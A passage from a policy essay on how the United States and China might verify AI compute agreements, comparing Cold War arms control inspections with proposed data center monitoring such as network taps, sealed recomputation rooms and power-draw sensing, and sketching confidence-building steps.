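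The two countries next set out to settle a technical dispute by experiment. In 1974 they had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion and had not ratified the treaty. The Soviet side preferred seismometers, which work from far away. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which a cable runs down a hole near the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and engineers use electrical signals to measure how fast it shortens and then calculate the yield from that speed.

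In January 1988, 20 Americans spent five days at Semipalatinsk. They saw laboratories, measuring instruments and the procedure for staging a test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*. Soviet experts then visited Nevada. In August and September, each side measured one explosion at the other's site. The verification rules of 1990 allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that year, 16 years after it was signed. The leader of the Soviet technical team in Nevada said that meeting American physicists had mattered more than the measurements, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The meetings may have mattered more, but they can't explain why the experiment took place, because Gorbachev and Reagan had already decided to cooperate.

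### At the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, which the two countries signed in December 1987, thirty Americans lived next to the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years to check that no banned missiles came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, as described by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

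| Arrangement | What the visitors could check | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm inspections | The size and type of an exercise | Defense installations, ships, the inside of vehicles |
| Joint experiment at the test sites | The yield of one explosion on each side | The design of the bomb |
| Votkinsk and Utah | Shipments large enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages | The factory floor, smaller shipments |

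The inspectors could walk around the fence and measure what left through the gate. They did not need to know how the factory built its missiles or how well the missiles worked. The arrangement still led to a dispute in March 1990, when the Soviet side sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them because the two governments had not agreed on how to use the scanner. They settled the dispute within weeks, and the inspectors stayed.

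The United States signed this treaty while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking older ones. The Soviets had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, and Egel and Vaynman point out that Moscow did not deal with the violation until 1989. Past cheating gave the Americans a reason to insist on inspectors in the new agreement.

### When a rival becomes harder to read

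Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, published in February 2026, concludes from a collection of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 that inspection doesn't have to wait until rivals trust each other. It finds that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics, such as a new leader or serious unrest, makes an agreement more likely because it makes the rival harder to predict.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 20 without inspectors but only 5 with them, because it finds out in time to respond. Admitting and sending inspectors reduces its payoff by 1.

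| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspectors | Value with inspectors | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −4.5 | No deal |
| 50% | −5 | +1.5 | A deal with inspectors |
| 5% | +8.5 | +8.25 | Restraint without inspectors |

A government that is nearly sure its rival will cheat refuses any deal. If upheaval makes it less sure, a deal may become worth the risk, but only with inspectors. Vaynman calls this "risking". Governments that used to trust each other may respond to the same kind of doubt by "hedging", or writing down an informal understanding and adding light monitoring.

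The INF talks fit the first path. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 midterms. Neither side knew what the other would do, and Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably helped.

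The finding is an average over three centuries, so it can't predict any one negotiation, and upheaval can also bring a more hostile leader to power. It suggests that Chinese officials may reassess American intentions now that the Republicans have lost both houses of Congress. However, China has had the same leader since 2012, whereas the Soviet Union had a new one in 1987.

### Inspections that failed or never took place

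Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that visits would not catch cheats but would expose American trade secrets and biodefense work. Daley adds that governments had also quarreled over export controls. The United States, Britain and Russia had tried letting experts visit each other's sites in the early 1990s. Russian teams toured American drug plants, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped.

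No government has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused Iran, Russia and Syria of breaking the treaty. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site, will probably face a demand in return, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments avoid accusing a country that a great power protects. The right may still deter some cheating, but the record would not show it. The convention also lets the host keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. A data center's logs might not last that long, though traces of a nerve agent can.

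Inspectors can succeed at their task and still prove the host's fears right, as happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. It destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovered a biological program that Iraq had denied. Governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. By then the United States and Britain had already bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

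The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no active weapons programs, but the United States invaded Iraq anyway. A host government could conclude that admitting spies is dangerous and that honest inspectors may not protect it either.

Even a working inspection system can end quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Critics thought its verification rules were too weak. The Heritage Foundation objected in *Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures*, partly because the treaty ended the monitoring of factories for mobile missiles. Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022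 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that sanctions on flights and visas kept its inspectors out of the United States, and six months later it suspended its participation in the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 after almost six years without an inspection.

### Whom should the inspectors work for?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organization supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. The reason is mostly practical, since a hundred governments cannot arrange visits to each other the way two can.

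If the United States and China followed this record, they would inspect each other. But the percentages describe what governments chose, not how well it worked, and many of the two-party treaties come from one rivalry. The percentages are also consistent with a total of only three two-party arrangements that used an institution's inspectors. Argentina and Brazil show that such an arrangement can work. In 1991, after military rule had ended in both countries, they set up a joint agency to check each other's nuclear programs. The agency's Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and its Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones, and the IAEA checks the sites as well. But the two countries were much friendlier by then than the United States and China are now.

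Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organization for AI, with three layers:

- A monitoring network would constantly collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with whatever companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and respond to anomalies or requests from member states.
- A large enough anomaly in computing use would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation.

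The automatic trigger is the most original part, and it would help with the silence around chemical weapons. It would also reopen the 1963 dispute. If the network checked 300 data centers every month and raised a false alarm 1% of the time, it would produce 36 false alarms a year, and governments would have to decide how many justified a visit. In 1959, Western negotiators asked for automatic inspections based on technical criteria. The Soviet Union refused because it would lose control over who came and when, and China might refuse for the same reason.

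*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a more gradual route to an international AI agency. The agency would begin by testing models and would try data center inspections only in its fifth and last phase, when it had staff and agreed standards. It would be built from a network of government AI institutes that had no Chinese member when the paper appeared, so the Chinese government might see it as an American club. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns AI researchers not to confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programs with arms control inspections between rivals. An agreement between the United States and China would be arms control, whoever employed the inspectors.

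Inspectors would be hard to recruit under any arrangement. International inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An agency that paid 100 inspectors $500,000 each would spend $50 million a year, more than three times the budget of CAISI, the American government's testing body. Two large governments could easily afford this. They would find it harder to stop inspectors from leaving a year later to work for an inspected company or its competitor.

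The cheap alternative is to borrow experts from governments or companies, as UNSCOM did. They would know the technology, but their loyalties would be in doubt. An agency that paid its own staff well would avoid the worst conflicts of loyalty, but China would still worry about its American employees, and the United States about its Chinese ones. Under mutual inspection, each side would at least know whom the inspectors worked for and could plan its precautions. That makes mutual inspection the more realistic choice for counting chips. If inspectors had to read logs or code, an international or joint agency would be worth the extra trouble, because it could report whether a site complied without passing the details to a rival.

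### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The inspectors at Votkinsk could stay outside because a missile has to leave the factory by road, whereas a finished AI model can leave a data center through a cable. AI chips also have both civilian and military uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, which has no civilian use, but chemical inspectors also visit plants that make phosgene, a First World War poison gas that industry uses to make plastics. More importantly, an instrument can identify a chemical, but someone has to judge whether a model is dangerous. A limit on compute avoids that judgment, but only as long as compute is a fair guide to what a model can do.

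Private companies own most of the American sites, so any secrets lost to inspectors would be theirs. Hercules was private too, but it made missile motors for the government, so the government could easily get its cooperation. AI developers, by contrast, sell mainly to the public and compete with one another. Private ownership need not rule out inspections. The American chemical industry helped design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for the treaty, while the drug industry opposed inspections for biological weapons. AI companies could support inspections or oppose them, and negotiators would do well to involve them early.

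The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect rules for AI to need continuous revision, as AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The test ban also became easier to verify over time, because seismologists kept getting better at detecting explosions and the size of a militarily useful test did not shrink to match. In AI, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed compute limit will catch less each year. The Group of Scientific Experts had 20 years, but an equivalent group for AI would have to produce something useful in one or two.

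The last difference is that neither government accepts the other as an equal in AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and that AI may offer no such basis for restraint. Parity was less complete than this suggests. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In 1958, a panel of American scientists favored a test ban partly because further testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead in nuclear weapons. An American president could accept inspectors in AI data centers for the same reason, if a limit on training runs would keep China behind, which Beijing already suspects is the purpose of such limits.

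## Could equipment or a sealed room replace the foreign inspector?

Several research groups want to monitor a data center's cables much as the inspectors at Votkinsk monitored a factory gate. Equipment would record the data passing through, computers would check it, and the inspecting state would learn only whether the host's claim was true. A human visitor might learn less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford points out that a person standing next to a computer can find out essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

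*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, gives one of the most detailed plans. The system is for two governments that each expect the other to cheat and spy. Technicians could add it to existing data centers, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built the whole system yet.

### From the cable to the verdict

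The host first cuts off a group of AI servers from everything except a monitored connection. For inference, the group might contain a few hundred chips. The system then works like this:

1. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass fiber, copies all the traffic on the connection. The copy goes to a network tap, a device that records or checks the traffic on a data link, which the inspecting state supplies.
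2. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data. Only hashes leave the building.
3. A second splitter shows the host everything the tap sends out. The host calculates the same hashes itself and compares them. It also resends them on its own schedule, so that the tap cannot hide a message in the timing. The inspecting state gets a copy of the resent signal to make sure the host changed nothing.
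4. The host keeps the original data, along with a list of what each stretch contained, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
5. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random and asks about them over a link that carries light in one direction only.
6. The host sends the matching data, the model and its settings into a sealed room inside the data center. The room holds at least three separate computers, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hash, runs the calculation again and compares the result with the agreed rules.
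7. If the computers agree, a short signed verdict leaves the room and both governments see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If the host says that one stretch of traffic was an approved model answering a customer, the computers in the sealed room run that model on the customer's question again. If the same answer comes out, the claim holds, and the inspecting state never learns the question, the answer or the customer's name. This comes close to the filterability that Daley asks for, because the host can check everything that leaves the room. A rigged computer could still leak one bit of information with each false disagreement, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

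### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Governments have good reason to distrust electronics from a rival. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding a circuit or changing the layout, and the change would be hard to find with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. China's complaint about the H20 shows how the same suspicion would arise over AI.

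Cankaya proposes that each government trust only its own computers and watch what the other's computers send. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones without processors, such as the splitters and the one-way links. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope, or swap it for a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

The computers in the sealed room still need powerful AI chips to repeat the calculations, and both governments may be unable to vouch for those chips. Each government would therefore control the chips through a small, simple device of its own. The device gives them the calculation but not the result the host claims, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. The device then compares the two results itself.

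The sealed room is still a lot to ask of an AI developer, because a computer supplied by a rival government would read the developer's model weights. Only the walls and the control of outgoing signals would keep the weights secret. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits leaked from the room could matter, whereas a small leak from the ordinary servers might be tolerable. The room could hold as few as three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center.

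Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They would let the host prove that it had done a calculation correctly without showing anyone the data. These proofs are still slow. In one test on a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof for a single request took a chip about 13 minutes. In a later update, Cankaya called the June plan already outdated, partly because such proofs could be practical sooner than he had estimated there. Hosts would benefit, since a rival's computer would no longer need to process their secret data.

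### What a clean sample proves

The inspecting state doesn't have to check every record. Suppose a share *p* of them break the rules and it picks *n* at random. Each pick misses a violation with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest share of violations that would still have a 5% chance of escaping, set

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

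*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 checks without a failure, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the records. A site with a billion records a day needs no more checks than one with a million, so the method is practical even at large sites.

But 1% of a very large site is still a lot of compute. The table applies the rule to Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. As in the earlier example, it assumes 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers.

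| Checks without a failure | Violations below (95% confidence) | Same share of Colossus 2, in H100s | Time for those chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 44,000 | 1 week |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4,400 | 9 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 440 | 1.8 years |

The total number of checks made during a violation matters more than the number made on any one day. If the inspecting state made only 300 checks in total, the host might still be able to finish a forbidden training run in three weeks. If it made 300 checks a day, it would make more than 6,000 in those three weeks, and a host that broke the rules in 1% of its records would almost certainly fail at least one.

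The formula counts records rather than the computation behind them, so a few unusually large jobs could account for a larger share of the compute than of the records. Inspectors could partly correct for this by checking large jobs more often. The formula also assumes that every check of a violating record detects the violation. If only half did, the bound would double to 6/*n*. Most importantly, the sample can only include records that the taps made, so it provides no information about undeclared sites.

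Technical faults would also cause false alarms. If they spoil one honest record in 10,000, then 300 checks a day will produce about one unexplained failure a month. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch doesn't show whether a cosmic ray or a treaty violation caused it. Readers of the draft objected that a dishonest host could exploit this, because an inspecting state that had seen many harmless alarms might start to ignore them. Cankaya wants engineers to learn the typical faults in advance and governments to agree on an investigation that always ends in a finding of error or bad faith, but nobody has worked out that procedure. A procedure would be easier to design for a simple rule, such as a list of approved models, than for one that required computers to infer what a customer intended.

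### Training is harder to check

The plan suits inference much better than training, but most proposed limits apply to training. For training, the monitored group would have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle its extremely fast internal links. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and examining finished models until someone can verify training properly. Checking inference could still expose some hidden training, because the repeated calculations show how much of the chips' capacity the declared work used and how much was left for other work.

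Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They would put it where the data center connects to the outside world, which should make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building but would not stop the run itself. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and one AI server would be enough to test it.

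The largest remaining worry for Cankaya and colleagues is calculations that don't repeat exactly. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, so repeating a calculation honestly can give a slightly different answer. If the inspecting state tolerates small differences, the host can hide information in them. The researchers estimate that, in the worst case, a site of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

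Exact repetition would close this gap. Cankaya found that inference repeats exactly if the host records details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this in a leading model. One reader of Cankaya's draft accepted the point for inference but not for training, and warned that making every training run repeatable would mean re-engineering all the software. If monitored chips became much slower or less convenient, developers would also have a reason to move their best work elsewhere.

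### Other ways to check without looking

Three other approaches also try to limit what a rival sees. The table compares them with Cankaya's plan.

| Approach | What the inspecting state would learn | What both governments would have to accept | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and a sealed room | Whether sampled work matches its description | A rival's equipment inside the data center | Parts in pilots |
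| Features built into AI chips | Whether a chip ran approved code, or how much it calculated | The chip's maker | Some on sale, most years away |
| A jointly verified data center | Whether secret data pass an agreed test | A shared building that holds both sides' secrets | Proposal |
| Power or current measurement | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared work | Sensors next to the chips | Laboratory tests |

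Some recent chips, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner and lets outsiders confirm what code is running. This could allow a quick start on the newest chips. Ansari notes that the H100 also has counters that track its operations. But its makers designed them for debugging, and the chip's own software can access them, so they would be weak evidence against a government. A tamper-resistant counter might take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but according to Ansari it has no working prototype yet.

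Any new chip function of this kind would probably need help from Nvidia and Huawei, and each government would suspect the other's company. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that no one can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think engineers could design and install equipment outside the chip much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work.

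Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the governments would build, maintain and guard together. As in Cankaya's plan, the host would first hand over hashes of its data, which would reveal any later changes. The hashes would come from the chips' confidential computing features or from devices on the network. The host would later send the data itself to the neutral data center, where both governments could run their tests without seeing each other's secrets.

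A single shared building would be easier to guard than a sealed room at every site. But the host would have to send its most valuable data there, and the government of the country where the building stood might be able to seize it. Cankaya would not let the data leave the host's own facility, even encrypted. That seems easier for a developer to accept, though the two governments would then have many rooms to protect. Harack and colleagues also suggest studying data centers in shipping containers. Inspectors could check a container before the armed forces moved it to a secret location, which might reduce the military exemptions both governments would want.

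They think such a system could verify rules for data centers within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Their estimate is less optimistic than it may sound, because it already allows for developers spreading training across many small sites and for rules that cover secret military work. It still depends on governments deciding to pay for the system and let it in.

### What electricity can reveal

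A power meter reveals no code, customer names or model weights, and the host can't easily argue that it steals anything. Unfortunately, it also says rather little about how much the chips calculated. The energy a chip uses is roughly

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The inspecting state can measure power draw but doesn't know the energy used per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, depending mostly on the number format. The same power reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

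They then calculated that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work, even if the inspecting state knew the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A power meter alone would therefore be nearly useless for enforcing a cap.

Recomputation, in which the inspecting state repeats the declared work and measures its energy use, would make the meter more useful by lowering the upper figure to 0.34. Further restrictions, including an assumption about what kind of work the host would hide, would lower it to 0.059. But the inspecting state would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a practical way to read that from outside. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, and how to extend the result to a whole data center is an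 open question.

Measuring the pattern of the current works much better for a different purpose, checking whether a chip is doing only what the host declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the pattern of the declared work (reading prompts, producing answers and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. Although it was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, typically after three seconds.

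The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a probe each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real site would need a way to combine the signals. Kimpson tested a single small model on a single chip, and did not test a host that adapts its disguise to the detector. Other teams have taught programs to recognize training directly, with accuracies of 97% (Gargiulo and Kulp) and 98% (Rahman and Tajdari). But Kimpson notes that detection fell as low as 43% against one disguise the program had not learned from.

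Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work, made on the host's own chips. When Kimpson left some declared work out of one part of that recording, the program missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on the declared work, so nothing indicated a problem. Kimpson concludes that the inspecting state must witness the recording and later test the program with known examples of training, so someone would have to be there for both.

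### The 2026 pilots

Engineers have begun to combine these parts. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. It also hosted the chip and the probe for Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures.

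Lucid's arrangement is the more useful precedent for diplomacy, because neither government would rely on a system that only its designers had attacked. A treaty would need a similar test in which American and Chinese attackers each try to steal secrets as well as to cheat. Both pilots are tiny, since a rack holds only dozens of chips.

### What people would still have to do

Every version of the sealed room depends on people having checked the building around it. A tap can fingerprint all the traffic on a cable, but it can't show that no second cable exists. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. Cankaya divides the work on site roughly as follows:

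| Constantly | From time to time, on random samples |
|---|---|
| Watch who enters and which devices they touch | Examine the splitters and one-way links |
| Guard the outer perimeter and the cables to the taps | Confirm who made each tap and computer |
| Listen for suspicious radio or sound signals | Test the sensors and check any seals |

Cameras and sensors could do some of the monitoring, but people would have to install them, and Cankaya's plan defers the details of secure installation. The host might also insist on guards and inspectors from different backgrounds who watch each other. At a large site, this could require more foreigners to be present for longer than an occasional visit to count chips would.

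Inspectors would, however, see much less, because they could trace cables and open cabinets without reading code, customer records or training data. That would answer many of the American objections. It would do less to meet China's, because inspectors would still have to count the hardware to look for chips outside the monitored group. The host could have its own computer compare serial numbers with the register and report only mismatches, but someone would have to check that it had scanned every rack.

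Equipment helps least at an undeclared site. A suspicious warehouse would have no taps on its cables and no sealed room inside, so the inspecting state would still have to ask to send people. One reader told Cankaya that the plan needs, at a minimum, a chip-tracking system that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important, but left it out of the plan as more political than technical.

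## Which steps could build enough confidence for inspection, and in what order?

Washington and Beijing would probably have to cooperate a good deal before either let the other's inspectors into a data center. Asia Society expects their AI talks to be a process of at least one to two years, rather than a negotiation that ends in a single treaty. Nobody has published a plan for the whole process, so the table combines proposals about dialogue, equipment and treaties, and orders the steps roughly by how much the host state would have to reveal.

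| Step | What a government reveals | What its rival learns | Has anything like it begun? | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared terms and a working incident channel | Some of its AI failures | Whether warnings arrive promptly and prove true | The leaders agreed on a channel in September, but it was not operating by mid-November | A quarrel over trade or Taiwan, or an unanswered call |
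| 2. Each state inspects its own sites | Nothing, unless it publishes its methods | Whether the other government can check its own companies | Only in part | A new government or company lobbying |
| 3. Exchanges between verification experts | How it would look for cheating | Which methods the other side might accept | Yes, unofficially | Arrests, visa refusals or export rules |
| 4. Joint tests of equipment on neutral hardware | Its skill at attacking and defending the equipment | Which equipment survives attacks from both sides | Only company pilots | The discovery of a back door |
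| 5. Exchanged declarations | The location and rough size of its sites | A baseline to compare with satellite images | No | Use of the data for sanctions |
| 6. Invited visits to civilian sites | Whatever stands on the route | How the host handles visitors | No | An accusation of spying |
| 7. Trial inspections | Chip counts or sampled logs at one or two sites | Whether the procedure finds planted errors | No | A leak |
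| 8. Routine inspections, then challenge inspections | The same facts at many sites, including suspected ones | Whether the host is complying | No | A blocked visit or withdrawal from the agreement |

### Words and warnings

In September 2026, two members of a US-China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals for limiting the military risks of AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported both. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines around the same systems and a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since the two governments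 could otherwise use the phrase to justify quite different amounts of machine autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

Inspection would need the same kind of work on definitions, even though an inspector in a data center could not check promises about military commands. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it further with another 4 × 10^24. This could count as two permitted runs or one forbidden run, depending on how they define a training run. The governments would have to agree on that definition before anyone visited a site.

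*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the incident channel in more detail than either government has. It proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity experts, and a joint review after each incident. The format comes from the talks on safety at sea that the American and Chinese armed forces have held since 1998. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what would happen after an alert. Bessent said in November that the new dialogue had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but neither government appears to have published an account of the session due that month.

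A channel also has to work in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials did not take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. Nobody in the Chinese system wants to respond until the leadership has decided what to say. That may take days, but an autonomous cyberattack could be over in minutes. Regular test messages would at least show whether anyone answers. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, sent one every hour.

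A few years of honest warnings would help a later inspection system, because each government could compare its rival's reports with its own intelligence. But governments can easily stop giving them. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times notes. A War on the Rocks article on confidence-building measures (2026) notes that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness. The article also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. It still favors them, partly because a government that suddenly abandons an established practice gives its rival early warning of trouble.

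### Inspectors at home

The United States and China could each inspect their own data centers without waiting for the other. This fits what Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did, and contacts between them would help both do it better. Sheehan expects the most important decisions about AI safety to come from within each country.

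Domestic inspectors would find out how long a chip count takes, which rooms hold customer data and what an escort needs to know. Their inspections would also show how far current practice is from what a rival would want. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says the EU, the United States and China all have some form of AI audit and self-reporting, but that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Ansari describes a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the top level, auditors would make short-notice visits, take apart samples of the hardware and monitor continuously for deception. The framework's designers call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Ansari considers ordinary periodic inspections usable now, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating would want something closer to the top level.

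A Chinese inspection agency would have a credibility problem abroad. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, says that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law consistently. It offers a partial answer from the civilian nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese bodies that are part of Party-led ministries. American officials would not accept a Chinese agency's word that a data center was following the rules, but they might accept the agency as a competent host that knew the site and could arrange access.

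This step is also the easiest to reverse in the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules within hours of taking office. A law would last longer than an executive order.

### Experts, then equipment

Experts have started work on verification without waiting for their governments. In a joint Chinese and Western study, Shih and colleagues treat oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary ways to verify a claim. This approach suits a gradual process, because people could start examining records before engineers finish the cryptography or the hardware. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

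*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification is one of the more suitable areas. Some other safety research can make a model more capable or require a developer to reveal how the model works. Methods for checking claims carry less of both risks, though explaining how a detector works also helps the other side fool it.

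Panda and James McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and want technical preparation to start even while a political opening looks unlikely. Both come from nuclear weapons policy, where they think the main obstacles to verification have been political, and they expect the same in AI. The Institute for Progress suggests using the official dialogue for some of this work and recommends that countries with national AI institutes build their technical capacity for verification together.

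The two sides already have some common ground. Dong, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider what a model did without revealing its weights or data. Cankaya's sealed room has a similar aim. American export rules could hinder joint work, since sharing unpublished details of controlled technology with a Chinese citizen can require a license. Published research is exempt, so the experts would do best to publish nearly everything, which would also keep either side from gaining a private advantage.

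As a rule of thumb for exchanges about safety methods in general, Sheehan suggests that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sheehan would start with ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. If detailed exchanges seemed too risky, the experts could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

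The next step would be to test the equipment itself. Engineers could set up a rack of AI chips in a country both sides can visit, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and run a model whose weights are already public, so that a leak would do no harm. American and Chinese teams would take turns hiding forbidden work and looking for it. They would also try to sneak data past the network taps. If the equipment caught all of 300 planted violations, the teams could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of violations of the kinds they had tried. But a government planning to cheat would not use its best hiding methods in the test. A successful test would therefore show only that the equipment catches known tricks, so each side would have to keep inventing new ones to test it against.

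Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 American and Soviet measurements of each other's nuclear explosions as a precedent for technical cooperation between rivals. A similar exercise on a rack of AI chips would be much easier to arrange than one on a nuclear test. The rack would hold dozens of chips, far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the new American rule on rented compute applies.

Export enforcement could provide more practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as well established but invasive, and video inspection as invasive mainly during setup. In a newer method that needs no visit, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away. The method reveals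 only the chip's location, but after the H20 dispute China would be suspicious of any American system for locating chips. Chinese engineers could examine it on the neutral rack first.

### From declarations to challenge inspections

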